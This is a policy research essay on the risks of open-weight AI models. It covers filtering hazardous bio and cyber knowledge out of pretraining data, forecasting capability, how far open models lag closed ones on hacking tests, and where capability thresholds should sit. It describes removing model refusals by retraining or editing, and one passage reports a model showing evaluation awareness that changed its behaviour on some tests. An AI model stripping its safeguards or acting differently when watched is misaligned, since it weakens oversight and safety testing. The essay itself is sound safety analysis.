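In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering on models that they trained from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on the full text as a baseline. For the others, they first removed documents that might teach knowledge related to biological weapons.

The filter had up to two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from papers on hazardous subjects. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small language model judged whether the remaining documents were hazardous, which took less than 1% of the compute used for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and discarded every document with two or more of the terms. This removed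 8.4% of documents from the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% from a final phase on higher-quality text.

The researchers trained the baseline model until it reached 50% on WMDP's biology questions, but they found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made two harder versions of the test. For the first, they removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. For the second, they scored each answer separately so that a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models scored below the baseline on the first version, though the best post-training safeguards lowered scores further. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

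The longest-answer shortcut may also have inflated the safety-gap scores for Llama and Qwen. The 1B Llama model scored 57% in biology, only 11 percentage points above the shortcut alone, so the smallest models may have had much less knowledge than their scores suggest. If so, knowledge grew more with model size than the accuracy figures show.

Filtering did not noticeably reduce the models' general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension. It also made the missing knowledge hard to add later. The filtered models withstood further training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times as much as existing post-training safeguards could. Further training on ordinary text, which a well-meaning user might do, did not teach the models the missing knowledge at all, but it quickly undid the post-training safeguards used for comparison.

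Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of the text the models originally learned from. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker able to start such retraining could probably afford to continue it. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good data, since text on truly dangerous work is harder to collect than the milder material in their experiment.

All their models were the same size, so the study can't show whether filtering works better or worse as models grow.

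### Removing individual tokens

Rathi and Radford (2026) measured the effect of model size directly in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Because models this small have too little dangerous capability to measure, the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, as a stand-in for separating hazardous knowledge from related harmless knowledge.

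The researchers removed individual tokens as well as whole documents. A classifier used context to judge whether each token concerned medicine. In one version, models could read the medical tokens but did not learn to predict them. In a stricter version, a placeholder replaced those tokens. An article that mentions a disease in passing could thus lose a few words and keep the rest. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens damaged knowledge of biology less than removing documents did.

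To measure how well filtering worked, Rathi and Radford tested how accurately each filtered model predicted medical text. They then estimated how much compute a model trained on unfiltered text would need to predict it equally well:

slowdown = compute of the filtered model / compute of an equally good unfiltered model

The slowdown grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. At 1.8 billion parameters, it was about 30-fold for document filtering and more than 7,000-fold for the stricter token filtering.

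These ratios can be converted to model sizes. The researchers trained each model on roughly the amount of text that makes the best use of its compute. By the usual rule, that amount is proportional to parameter count, so compute grows with the square of parameter count. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the 1.8B model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters. A slowdown of 7,000 means that it did about as well as an unfiltered model with about 22 million parameters.

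No model in the study was that small, so the figure of 7,000 probably depends on extrapolating the unfiltered trend below the sizes tested. The effect was clearly very large, but its exact size is uncertain.

The 1.8B models with token filtering also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Under the stricter version of this filtering, their written answers to health questions scored at least ten times lower for correctness than the unfiltered model's. Rathi and Radford could not use these tests on smaller models, because even the unfiltered ones were too weak. The trend with size therefore covers only how well the models predict medical text.

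The filtered models could still learn to refuse. After the same refusal training, the model with the stricter token filtering declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model did worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. A developer could therefore combine token filtering with refusal training, at least for a subject as distinct as medicine.

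### More effective filtering can still leave more knowledge

A filter can become more effective with scale even as the filtered models learn more of the dangerous knowledge. The next table shows a hypothetical case in which every hundredfold increase in a filtered model's compute has only the effect of a tenfold increase in an unfiltered model's.

| Compute of the filtered model | Compute of an equally good unfiltered model | Slowdown |
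|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The slowdown increases at each step, but the filtered model's knowledge also increases. Rathi and Radford similarly found that filtered models improved at predicting medical text as compute increased, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. Filtering of this kind would slow the growth of latent capability with scale, but not stop it.

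Rathi and Radford also measured how much retraining on medical text their models needed to match the unfiltered ones. Larger models needed less as a share of their pretraining compute, whichever safeguard they had. The share fell fastest for a form of unlearning, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. At 1.8 billion parameters, undoing the stricter token filtering took 13 times as much retraining as undoing the unlearning.

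Filtering gained an advantage over unlearning as models grew, but undoing the filtering took a smaller fraction of the compute used to pretrain the model. The absolute amount of compute needed could still have risen, because pretraining compute increased roughly 900-fold between the smallest and largest models.

It is uncertain whether these trends extend to the largest open-weight models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes one with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 1,500 times the size of the largest model Rathi and Radford trained. Commercial models are also trained on far more text for their size. Meta trained its 8B Llama model on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, while the usual rule for making the best use of compute is about 20.

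More text gives a filter more chances to miss something. Rathi and Radford's classifier scored 0.89 on a measure that combines how much medical text it caught with how often its flags were correct. If it did equally well on both, it missed about 11% of the medical tokens. They found that such errors weakened the filter, although setting the classifier to flag more text could compensate when there was enough pretraining compute. They also note a concern that models which learn efficiently could pick up a capability from a few mislabelled examples. If larger models learn more efficiently, the same error rate would matter more for them.

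Knowledge about weapons could be easier or harder to filter out than medical knowledge. It takes up much less text, so there is less to catch, but it may be harder to separate from legitimate biology.

### Weaker effects in commercial models

OpenAI also reduced the biology data for its gpt-oss models. According to Wallace and colleagues, the company reused hazard filters from GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To test whether the cut mattered, the researchers compared gpt-oss-120b with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar general abilities but without the same reduction in biology data. With refusals suppressed in both models, gpt-oss-120b did about as well in biology as its general abilities would predict.

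Wallace and colleagues conclude that the reduction brought no easy gain in safety. They add that an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The comparison tests the effect of halving the datasets, not the effect of the hazard filters, because the halving is the only difference between the two models that the paper mentions.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit cybersecurity skills in Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model it announced in October 2026. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training compute. According to Maier's summary of the announcement in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as Moonshot scaled up post-training. The company attributed this to security material in its mid-training data, used between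 pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both for the open release but kept general programming tasks.

Moonshot measured the effect on an internal set of recently disclosed flaws in real software, allowing three attempts at each. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had scored 33%. Additional training therefore raised the score by 57.5 percentage points, and removing the security material reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth.

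The removal may have had a somewhat larger effect than this suggests, because allowing three attempts pushes strong models' scores towards the maximum. If every attempt had the same chance of success and Kimi K3 also had three attempts, the success rate per attempt would be 13% for K3, 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one. The removal would then have undone a little over a quarter of the gain. Most of the gain remained by either measure.

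*Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot wanted to avoid open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making the model weak at hacking. Maier notes that outsiders can't check the comparison behind this aim, because Moonshot used an internal test.

### How much the filter removes

These studies removed very different amounts of material. O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly every relevant document and accepted losing many harmless ones. OpenAI halved several datasets, which may have left many copies of the same information.

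Suppose a fact appears in some number of documents, and a filter removes each one with the same probability. The next table shows the chance that at least one of them gets past the filter.

| Documents containing the fact | Filter removes 50% | Filter removes 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 94% | 19% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 64% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99% |

Halving the data almost never eliminates a fact. Even a thorough filter usually misses at least one copy when many documents contain the fact, although a model may not learn it from one surviving copy. Real filters also make correlated errors, such as missing every document in a certain language, so some facts would survive more often than the table suggests.

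If filtering removes only some of the dangerous material from the training data, larger models may still recover most of what a smaller model would miss, and latent capability would rise with size much as it does without filtering. More complete filtering would slow the rise, as it did in Rathi and Radford's experiment. It should work best on obscure facts, which appear in few documents. Larger models seem to have their greatest advantage in recalling such facts, so thorough filtering could remove the hazardous knowledge that depends most on size.

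### Facts and general skills

Filtering also works better on some targets than others. O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier studies that removed toxic text from training data and found the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. They suggest that filtering can suppress precise facts, which come from a small part of the training data, but not general tendencies such as toxicity.

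General skills are hard to filter out, for a similar reason. Exploiting a software flaw involves reading code, finding errors and testing solutions, all of which a model can learn from ordinary programming. Moonshot deliberately kept programming in its training. OpenAI's biology tests also depended partly on reasoning, such as finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which may be another reason halving the biology data made so little difference.

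The timing of Moonshot's intervention probably weakened it too. Kimi K3.1 Pro is built on K3, and Maier mentions removing material only from mid-training and reinforcement learning, so whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining would have remained. The version that scored 90.5% shows what the same base model can do when its developer adds security training. An attacker with suitable data and enough compute might recover some of the difference between the two versions, though Moonshot's figures don't show how much retraining this would take.

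For skills of this kind, removing specialist material probably reduces latent capability at each model size, but capability still grows with scale at nearly the same rate. If larger models or longer post-training improve programming in general, hacking ability is likely to improve too. Moonshot's results illustrate this only for post-training, because K3 and K3.1 Pro share the same base model.

### Facts supplied at run time

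A model can also use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 biology questions, with and without a scientific abstract that contained the answer. With the abstract, the filtered models did well. A post-training safeguard called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of hazardous text, reduced their ability to use the abstract. But no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and access to the abstracts at once.

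This weakness matters because a model with a web browser can look up much of what a filter removes. Browsing was one of the main sources of gpt-oss's gains in OpenAI's worst-case biology tests. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if dangerous information is easy to find, a person could search for it directly, so the model adds little. That argument is most convincing for single facts, but a capable model could still help a novice by finding the relevant papers, explaining them and combining their contents.

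When a model has web access, filtering its training data mainly withholds information that is missing from the web or hard to find there. For other information, the effect of model size would depend on how well models search for and use documents. O'Brien and colleagues tested this at only one size. Inkling-Small matched the much larger Inkling at finding information online. A filtered small model with a browser might therefore have nearly the same access to public hazardous information as an unfiltered large one, though not the same ability to act on it.

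## How well can the danger of an open release be forecast?

A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so it helps to know well in advance how dangerous a release is likely to be. Forecasters can extrapolate from model size or training compute, or they can track closed models and estimate how many months pass before an open-weight model matches them. The second method has the better record on cyberattacks so far, but neither predicts how much harm will follow.

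### Extrapolating from scale

No one appears to have published a full forecast of latent capability. The evidence on size, training and elicitation suggests the following procedure:

1. Make refusal-suppressed variants of models of several sizes, ideally from more than one family, and test them on hazardous tasks.
2. Choose a predictor. Training compute is usually better than parameter count, because it also reflects how much text a model learned from.
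3. Fit a curve to the best scores at each level of compute instead of the average ones, since an attacker would choose the best variant available.
4. Check the curve against models released later, which played no part in the fit.
5. Raise the forecast to allow for better post-training and for more computing at run time.
6. Estimate when a developer will release a model with that much compute, which turns the predicted score into a date.

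The published WMDP results for Llama can be used for a small test of the curve-fitting. The predictions below come from an S-shaped curve fitted to the accuracy of the 1B, 8B and 70B models against parameter count, with a floor of 25%, the score from guessing. Suppressing refusals hardly changed accuracy, so the results also apply to the altered models.

| Subject | 70B, actual | 405B, predicted | 405B, actual |
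|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Chemistry | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

The curve overestimated the score of the largest model, 405B, by 4 to 7 percentage points. Assuming that it would score the same as the 70B model would have underestimated it by 3 to 8 points. The average error is about 5 points for both methods, so the curve did no better than a forecast of no growth. Three models are too few to determine a curve, and a serious forecast would need many more.

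### Prescriptive scaling

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, had thousands. They combined about 5,000 existing test results with 2,400 models that they evaluated themselves, and asked what score a developer could expect to reach with a given amount of pretraining compute and current post-training methods. For each of six general tests, they fitted this curve:

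q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b·log₁₀C))

Here C is the pretraining compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set where the rise happens and how steep it is. The researchers wanted 98% of models to fall below the curve, so they gave a score above it 49 times as much weight as a score the same distance below it (0.98 against 0.02). This pushes the curve up towards the best models. They didn't use the single highest score at each level of compute because outliers are common.

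To test how well the curves held over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period and tested it on the next. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. An error of 2 points is large here, because only 2% of models should be above the curve and such an error could mean that 4% are. The average error over all six tests was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

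The curves also held up reasonably well on the newly evaluated models, some released as late as March 2026. Few of these models exceeded the older curves, except in mathematics, where the best scores kept rising, mainly among models with the most compute. A curve that was too high would also pass this check, so the result is better evidence that the curves didn't miss a surge than that they were accurate.

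The results support using compute instead of parameter count to forecast knowledge. A separate analysis by Zhang and colleagues estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach at the start and end of their data. On MMLU-Pro, a test that depends heavily on knowledge, that score rose from 15% to 52%, while the curve based on compute stayed fairly stable. A likely reason for the rise is that developers now train models of that size on much more text. In mathematics the estimate rose from 3% to 94%, and the compute curve shifted too. The kind of hazardous knowledge that WMDP measures may therefore be fairly predictable, but hacking ability, which improves with post-training as mathematics does, is likely to exceed what a curve fitted to older models predicts.

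GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score on browser exploits with no additional pretraining, and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved by a similar factor over Kimi K3 on Moonshot's internal test. Both new models arrived two or three months after the old ones. These are conspicuous successes, not a typical sample, but a forecaster who tests a model on its release day should allow for the same base model doing twice as well within a few months. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training could raise the whole curve, which would become clear only afterwards, when more new models than expected scored above the old curve.

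Forecasts also need an adjustment for run-time computing. At 10²⁴ operations of pretraining compute, the fitted curve puts the best attainable score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at 42%. CAISI measured 91% for GLM-5.2 on a harder selection of those questions. GLM-5.2 probably had several times as much pretraining compute, but CAISI also ran it at its maximum reasoning setting, whereas Zhang and colleagues followed the fixed procedure of a public leaderboard. The curve forecasts scores under that procedure and doesn't account for longer reasoning.

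Zhang and colleagues did not test hazardous subjects or suppress refusals. Extending their method to do both would mean altering and testing many models, though selecting them carefully might reduce the number. They recovered nearly the same curves with about 20% of the evaluation effort, and with 5% on two tests, by choosing models spread evenly over the range of compute.

### The lag behind closed models

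A simpler approach uses the lag between closed and open-weight models instead of predicting scores from scale. If open-weight models reach each level of capability a fairly constant number of months after closed ones, people will soon be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed one.

AISI published an estimate of this lag for cybersecurity in July 2026. It gave models 70 short tasks and allowed five attempts of 2.5 million tokens each. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones for specialists with more than ten years' experience. AISI also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. CAISI made its own comparison for GLM-5.2, using a statistical method that combines many tests into one scale.

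| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
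| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, simulated network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarised the lag as 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. The comparisons on the short tasks stayed the same when AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few network simulations, and a model that stalls in one may lack either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter.

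Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones depend on the tests used. CAISI found GLM-5.2 well behind Opus 4.6 on a private programming benchmark that no developer could have trained on, although Z.ai had placed it between two later Claude models on standard coding tests. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag across subjects at four months since January 2026. Its estimate for cybersecurity is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier.

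A shorter lag also doesn't necessarily mean that open models have become more similar to closed ones. The lag is roughly:

lag in months = difference in capability / monthly progress of closed models

On CAISI's scale, 400 points represent a tenfold change in the odds of solving a task. An open model that is 200 points behind closed models is five months behind if they gain 40 points a month. If they speed up to 80 points a month and the gap stays at 200 points, the lag falls to two and a half months. The fall in the lag from 6–10 months to 4–7 could therefore reflect faster progress by closed models as well as catching up by open ones.

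### A test of the forecast

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It was the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). AISI warned in July that its estimate of a 4 to 7 month lag did not predict whether open models would repeat this jump. If the lag did hold, an open-weight equivalent would appear between August and November.

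Whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as an equivalent to Mythos Preview. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July and planned to publish the weights by the 27th, less than four months after Mythos Preview. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 completed The Last Ones in 1 of 10 attempts, which, with so few attempts, is not clearly worse than Mythos Preview's 3 of 10. But the assessment also found that K3 could not turn any of 41 browser flaws into a complete attack, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 on average.

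GLM-5.3 followed in August and produced complete browser exploits about as often as Mythos Preview, which fits the early end of the window. But Barry's estimate of six or seven months, counted back from August, gives January or February, before Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

The clearest result came from Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared it with Mythos 5, a model from June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The two performed about equally, although neither completed the hardest network. If Mythos 5 is at least as capable as Mythos Preview, the April model, then an open equivalent of Mythos Preview existed by November at the latest. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". Moonshot had removed security material from K3.1 Pro's later training, and the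 match might otherwise have been closer or come sooner.

AISI had based its estimate of the lag on earlier open models, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so the forecast passed a real test. But it was only one forecast, its window was three months wide, and a strict or loose definition of "equivalent" would have moved the date by months.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the next, harder case, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI published the result on 1 December 2026, so if the lag holds, an open-weight model should be able to do the same by about July 2027.

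The lag between closed and open-weight models may not hold steady. The Trump administration's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. The Decoder suggests that K3 would have done so much better on general tests than on exploits if those outputs mostly covered general knowledge and programming. If open-weight developers rely on copying closed models, the lag depends partly on how much access they have to those models. Closed developers could lengthen it by restricting their most dangerous models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or by detecting the copying.

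### From a test score to harm

Even if a forecast of a model's test score is correct, several things must happen before anyone is harmed. Someone must want to carry out an attack, obtain the model, get usable help from it, complete the parts of the attack that the model can't do, and get past the target's defences.

How much a better model matters depends on how many of those steps it improves. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The whole attack succeeds about 6% of the time. If a model makes one step certain to succeed, that rises to 12.5%. If it raises all four steps to 80%, the attack succeeds 41% of the time. Tests of complete network attacks are therefore more informative than questions about separate facts or skills.

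A single exploit is often only one stage of an attack. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes how researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site. AISI's simulations cover more of an attack, but one of them, The Last Ones, has no active defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI and CAISI conclude from K3's success that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial network access.

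The danger also depends on who the attacker is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that testers specify in advance the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, equipment, money and time. A model with a given score could greatly help a well-funded group with a laboratory but give a lone beginner almost no help. Casper, Kamachee and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, add that mistakes by developers, distributors and governments can each contribute to an attack, so its likelihood depends on more than the model.

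In biology, the evidence is weakest on whether a model's knowledge translates into usable help. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This does not establish that the models would provide such help, and more testing of the same kind may not settle the question. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor quoted in the taxonomy paper, told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

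A controlled trial would directly measure how much a model helps novices. Researchers would randomly assign novices to work with a model or with only the internet, give both groups the same harmless laboratory tasks, and compare how many succeed. No published trial appears to have done this with open-weight models whose refusals have been suppressed, or compared models of different sizes.

One difficulty is that trials need many participants. A trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 20% to 40%. If the task is so hard that only 5% succeed without help, detecting a rise to 10% takes about 430 people in each group. Laboratory trials of that size take a long time, and with a lag of 4 to 7 months, better open models could appear before the results.

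### Who can get and run a dangerous model

Downloads vary widely between models and don't simply follow capability. One month after its release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss at the same stage, and 10% as many as DeepSeek R1, according to CAISI. Yet it outscored both on one of CAISI's two hacking tests and beat DeepSeek R1 on the other. Downloads are also a poor measure of how many people use a model, since one company may download it many times and then serve it to thousands of people. No one seems to have systematically measured how soon altered copies of new models appear or how many people use them, so any forecast of misuse lacks important data.

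Running the largest models takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at half a byte per parameter its weights fill 1.4 terabytes, nearly all the memory of eight high-end chips with 180 gigabytes each. Maier places K3.1 Pro in the same size class. But attackers don't need to own such chips, because they can rent cloud servers, which CAISI used to run GLM-5.2.

Hosting services lower the cost further. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full 100-million-token attempt on The Last Ones cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the cheapest of these models, also made the least progress. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports a cost of about $42 per successful run for K3.1 Pro on the newer networks.

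Those prices are for released models. Someone with an altered copy must rent the hardware or find a host willing to run it, and a developer's own service can watch for abuse. Cyberattackers may not need to alter the model, though, since K3.1 Pro refused no tasks when AISI tested it as released. Size and cost are more of an obstacle in biology, where released models refuse more often, but well-funded attackers can easily pay the hourly price.

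### How much does one more release add?

Many defenders of open release accept that the models are capable but argue that publishing another one changes little. This marginal-risk argument is most convincing in cybersecurity, where the same model can find a flaw for an attacker to exploit or a defender to fix.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders have the advantage if they adopt AI quickly. They outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can check their own software before release. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation by traditional means, so they gain less from AI than defenders who are currently losing. Attackers already have open-weight models only months behind the best closed ones, and can train them further for attacks. On this view, withholding a new model mostly deprives people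 who follow the rules. Saxe also notes that AI tools for deceiving people have been available for several years without transforming crime.

Open weights have benefits for defenders. As AISI points out, an organisation can run an open-weight model privately, without sending data to the provider, adapt it to its own systems and rely on it not to change or disappear. A bank could use one to search its confidential code for flaws.

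Events in 2026 give this position some support. In early October, Lambert argued that even if Mythos Preview had been openly released in April, it would have led to more attacks of a familiar kind, not a catastrophe. By then, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for more than a month with little visible effect. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed later that month. Lambert largely stood by the argument but admitted to being "nervous about it". The disclosures don't settle the question, because many may have come from defenders finding flaws to fix, and there is no clear evidence of how many came from open-weight models.

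One reply is that AI may help attackers more than defenders. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and can tolerate many failures, while a defender has to find and fix every serious flaw, using tools reliable enough to trust with important systems. The taxonomy paper cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term. The advantages Saxe describes also carry over poorly to biology, because a new vaccine takes far longer to develop and deliver than a software fix, which companies can distribute in days.

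Another reply is that small additions accumulate. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 24% in June, Kimi K3 32% in July and GLM-5.3 54% in August. Moonshot could have argued that K3 added only 8 points to what people could already download. Z.ai could have compared GLM-5.3 with K3 instead of its own earlier model and counted 22 points. The total increase since June was 30 points in about two months. If every developer compares its model with the latest rival, no single release may look decisive, however much the total rises.

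Measuring risk from a fixed starting point would show the total increase, but it would also blame each developer for increases that others had already caused and ignore any improvement in defences since then. Bengio and colleagues say the choice of baseline is a main reason marginal risk is hard to interpret.

Measuring marginal risk in time avoids part of the difficulty. If a rival will publish an equally capable model in two months, an open release now gives attackers the capability two months earlier and defenders two months less to prepare. The harm is small if defenders have already fixed most of the flaws the model can find, and large if they are still working through them. But this estimate assumes that the rival will go ahead. If several developers each justify a release by pointing to the others, they can all be right about the two months, and the capability still becomes public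 sooner than if they had all waited.

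## What should trigger a safety threshold?

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards or withholds a release. Whether a model reaches it can depend more on which version testers examine than on the model's size.

The Llama results in biology illustrate this. Suppose a regulator set a threshold of 0.6 on effective dangerous capability. The cut-off would be arbitrary, because nobody knows at what score, if any, a model becomes dangerous.

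None of the eleven released models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested reaches the 0.6 threshold. Qwen 1.5B, one of the smallest, scores highest at 0.50, while Llama 405B scores 0.03. With refusals suppressed, the retrained Llama variants scored 0.53 at 8B and 0.64 at 70B. Interpolation on a logarithmic scale of model size suggests they would cross the threshold at about 31B. The edited variants, which complied with more requests, scored 0.56 at 3B and 0.73 at 8B, so by the same method they would cross at about 4B.

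The next table gives the estimated size at which Llama models would reach this threshold and two others.

| Threshold | Released | Retrained | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Not reached | 5B | 2B |
| 0.6 | Not reached | 31B | 4B |
| 0.7 | Not reached | Not reached | 7B |

Whether a model is edited or retrained makes an eightfold difference to the size at which it crosses a threshold of 0.6. Tests of the released models would give no warning at any size from 1B to 405B. The choice of threshold also matters much more for retraining, the weaker alteration. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.7 moves the crossing size for edited variants from 4B to 7B, but no retrained variant reaches 0.7.

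A model can even cross the threshold by accident. One of the 8B Llama variants trained further on only safe replies scores 0.63.

### What different triggers catch

The next table applies five possible rules to the Llama models. For each model size, it uses the highest-scoring variant with refusals suppressed. The alarm at 0.43 is an example of a safety margin. It is set at half the odds of a 0.6 score, which is 0.75 to 1 instead of 1.5 to 1.

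| Trigger | 1B | 3B | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model scores 0.6 | No | No | No | No | No |
| Suppressed variant scores 0.6 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Suppressed variant scores 0.43 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training compute above 10²⁵ operations | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Training compute above 10²⁶ operations | No | No | No | No | No |

Testing the released model takes little effort and shows what anyone can get from it without altering it. Such a test would catch a model like GLM-5.2, which carried out many hacking tasks without refusing. But it misses any capability hidden by refusals, so it suits hosted models better than open-weight ones.

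Testing refusal-suppressed variants reveals that hidden capability. Making the variants takes little computing power, so most of the cost lies in designing realistic tests, paying experts and keeping the altered copies secure. The tests can still miss what further training would add, as the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 showed. They can also mislead if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes such a problem in Muse Spark, which Meta first offered without publishing its weights. The testing organisation Apollo Research found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen in any model. Meta's follow-up found an effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

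Training compute is easy to check, and a developer can calculate it before training begins. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. Among these Llama models, only the 405B model would exceed the European threshold, and none would exceed the Californian one. A 31B model trained on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold. Compute thresholds also don't account for improvements in efficiency, although California's count includes later training as well as pretraining.

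These laws use compute to decide which developers have extra duties, not which models are too dangerous to release. That is a reasonable use of a measure that is easy to calculate. But a developer whose model falls below the threshold may have no legal duty to run the better tests that would reveal a problem.

Setting the threshold below the danger level gives developers time to act and allows for errors in testing, but it also causes more false alarms. In the table, for example, the 3B model triggers the alarm at 0.43 even though its strongest variant never reaches 0.6.

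### What the companies' frameworks require

Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta typically bases a model's risk rating on tests run before it adds safeguards, and it may train a version that doesn't refuse. If it is considering publishing the weights, it also trains the model in the dangerous subject to estimate the upper limit of its capability. It does the same for hosted models that customers can retrain.

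For most kinds of cyberattack, Meta begins with simple capture-the-flag challenges. It flags a model that solves at least 75% of the challenges in any category, given ten attempts at each. If every attempt had a 13% chance of success, a model would solve about 75% of the challenges within ten attempts, so the screen can flag a model that usually fails. Meta provisionally rates a flagged model as high-risk and won't deploy it as planned until harder tests have settled the rating. For example, a complete attack on a realistic company network that set off no alarms would confirm the high-risk rating.

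Meta releases a high-risk model only if safeguards reduce its risk to moderate or lower. Its example standard for biology requires safe responses to at least 80% of the requests in one refusal test, and to at least 40% when testers use adversarial prompts. A hosted model might meet this standard. But for open weights, Meta also considers adversaries who can train the model further, which usually removes ordinary refusals. Applied strictly, the policy would rule out open release of most high-risk models until developers have safeguards that resist further training.

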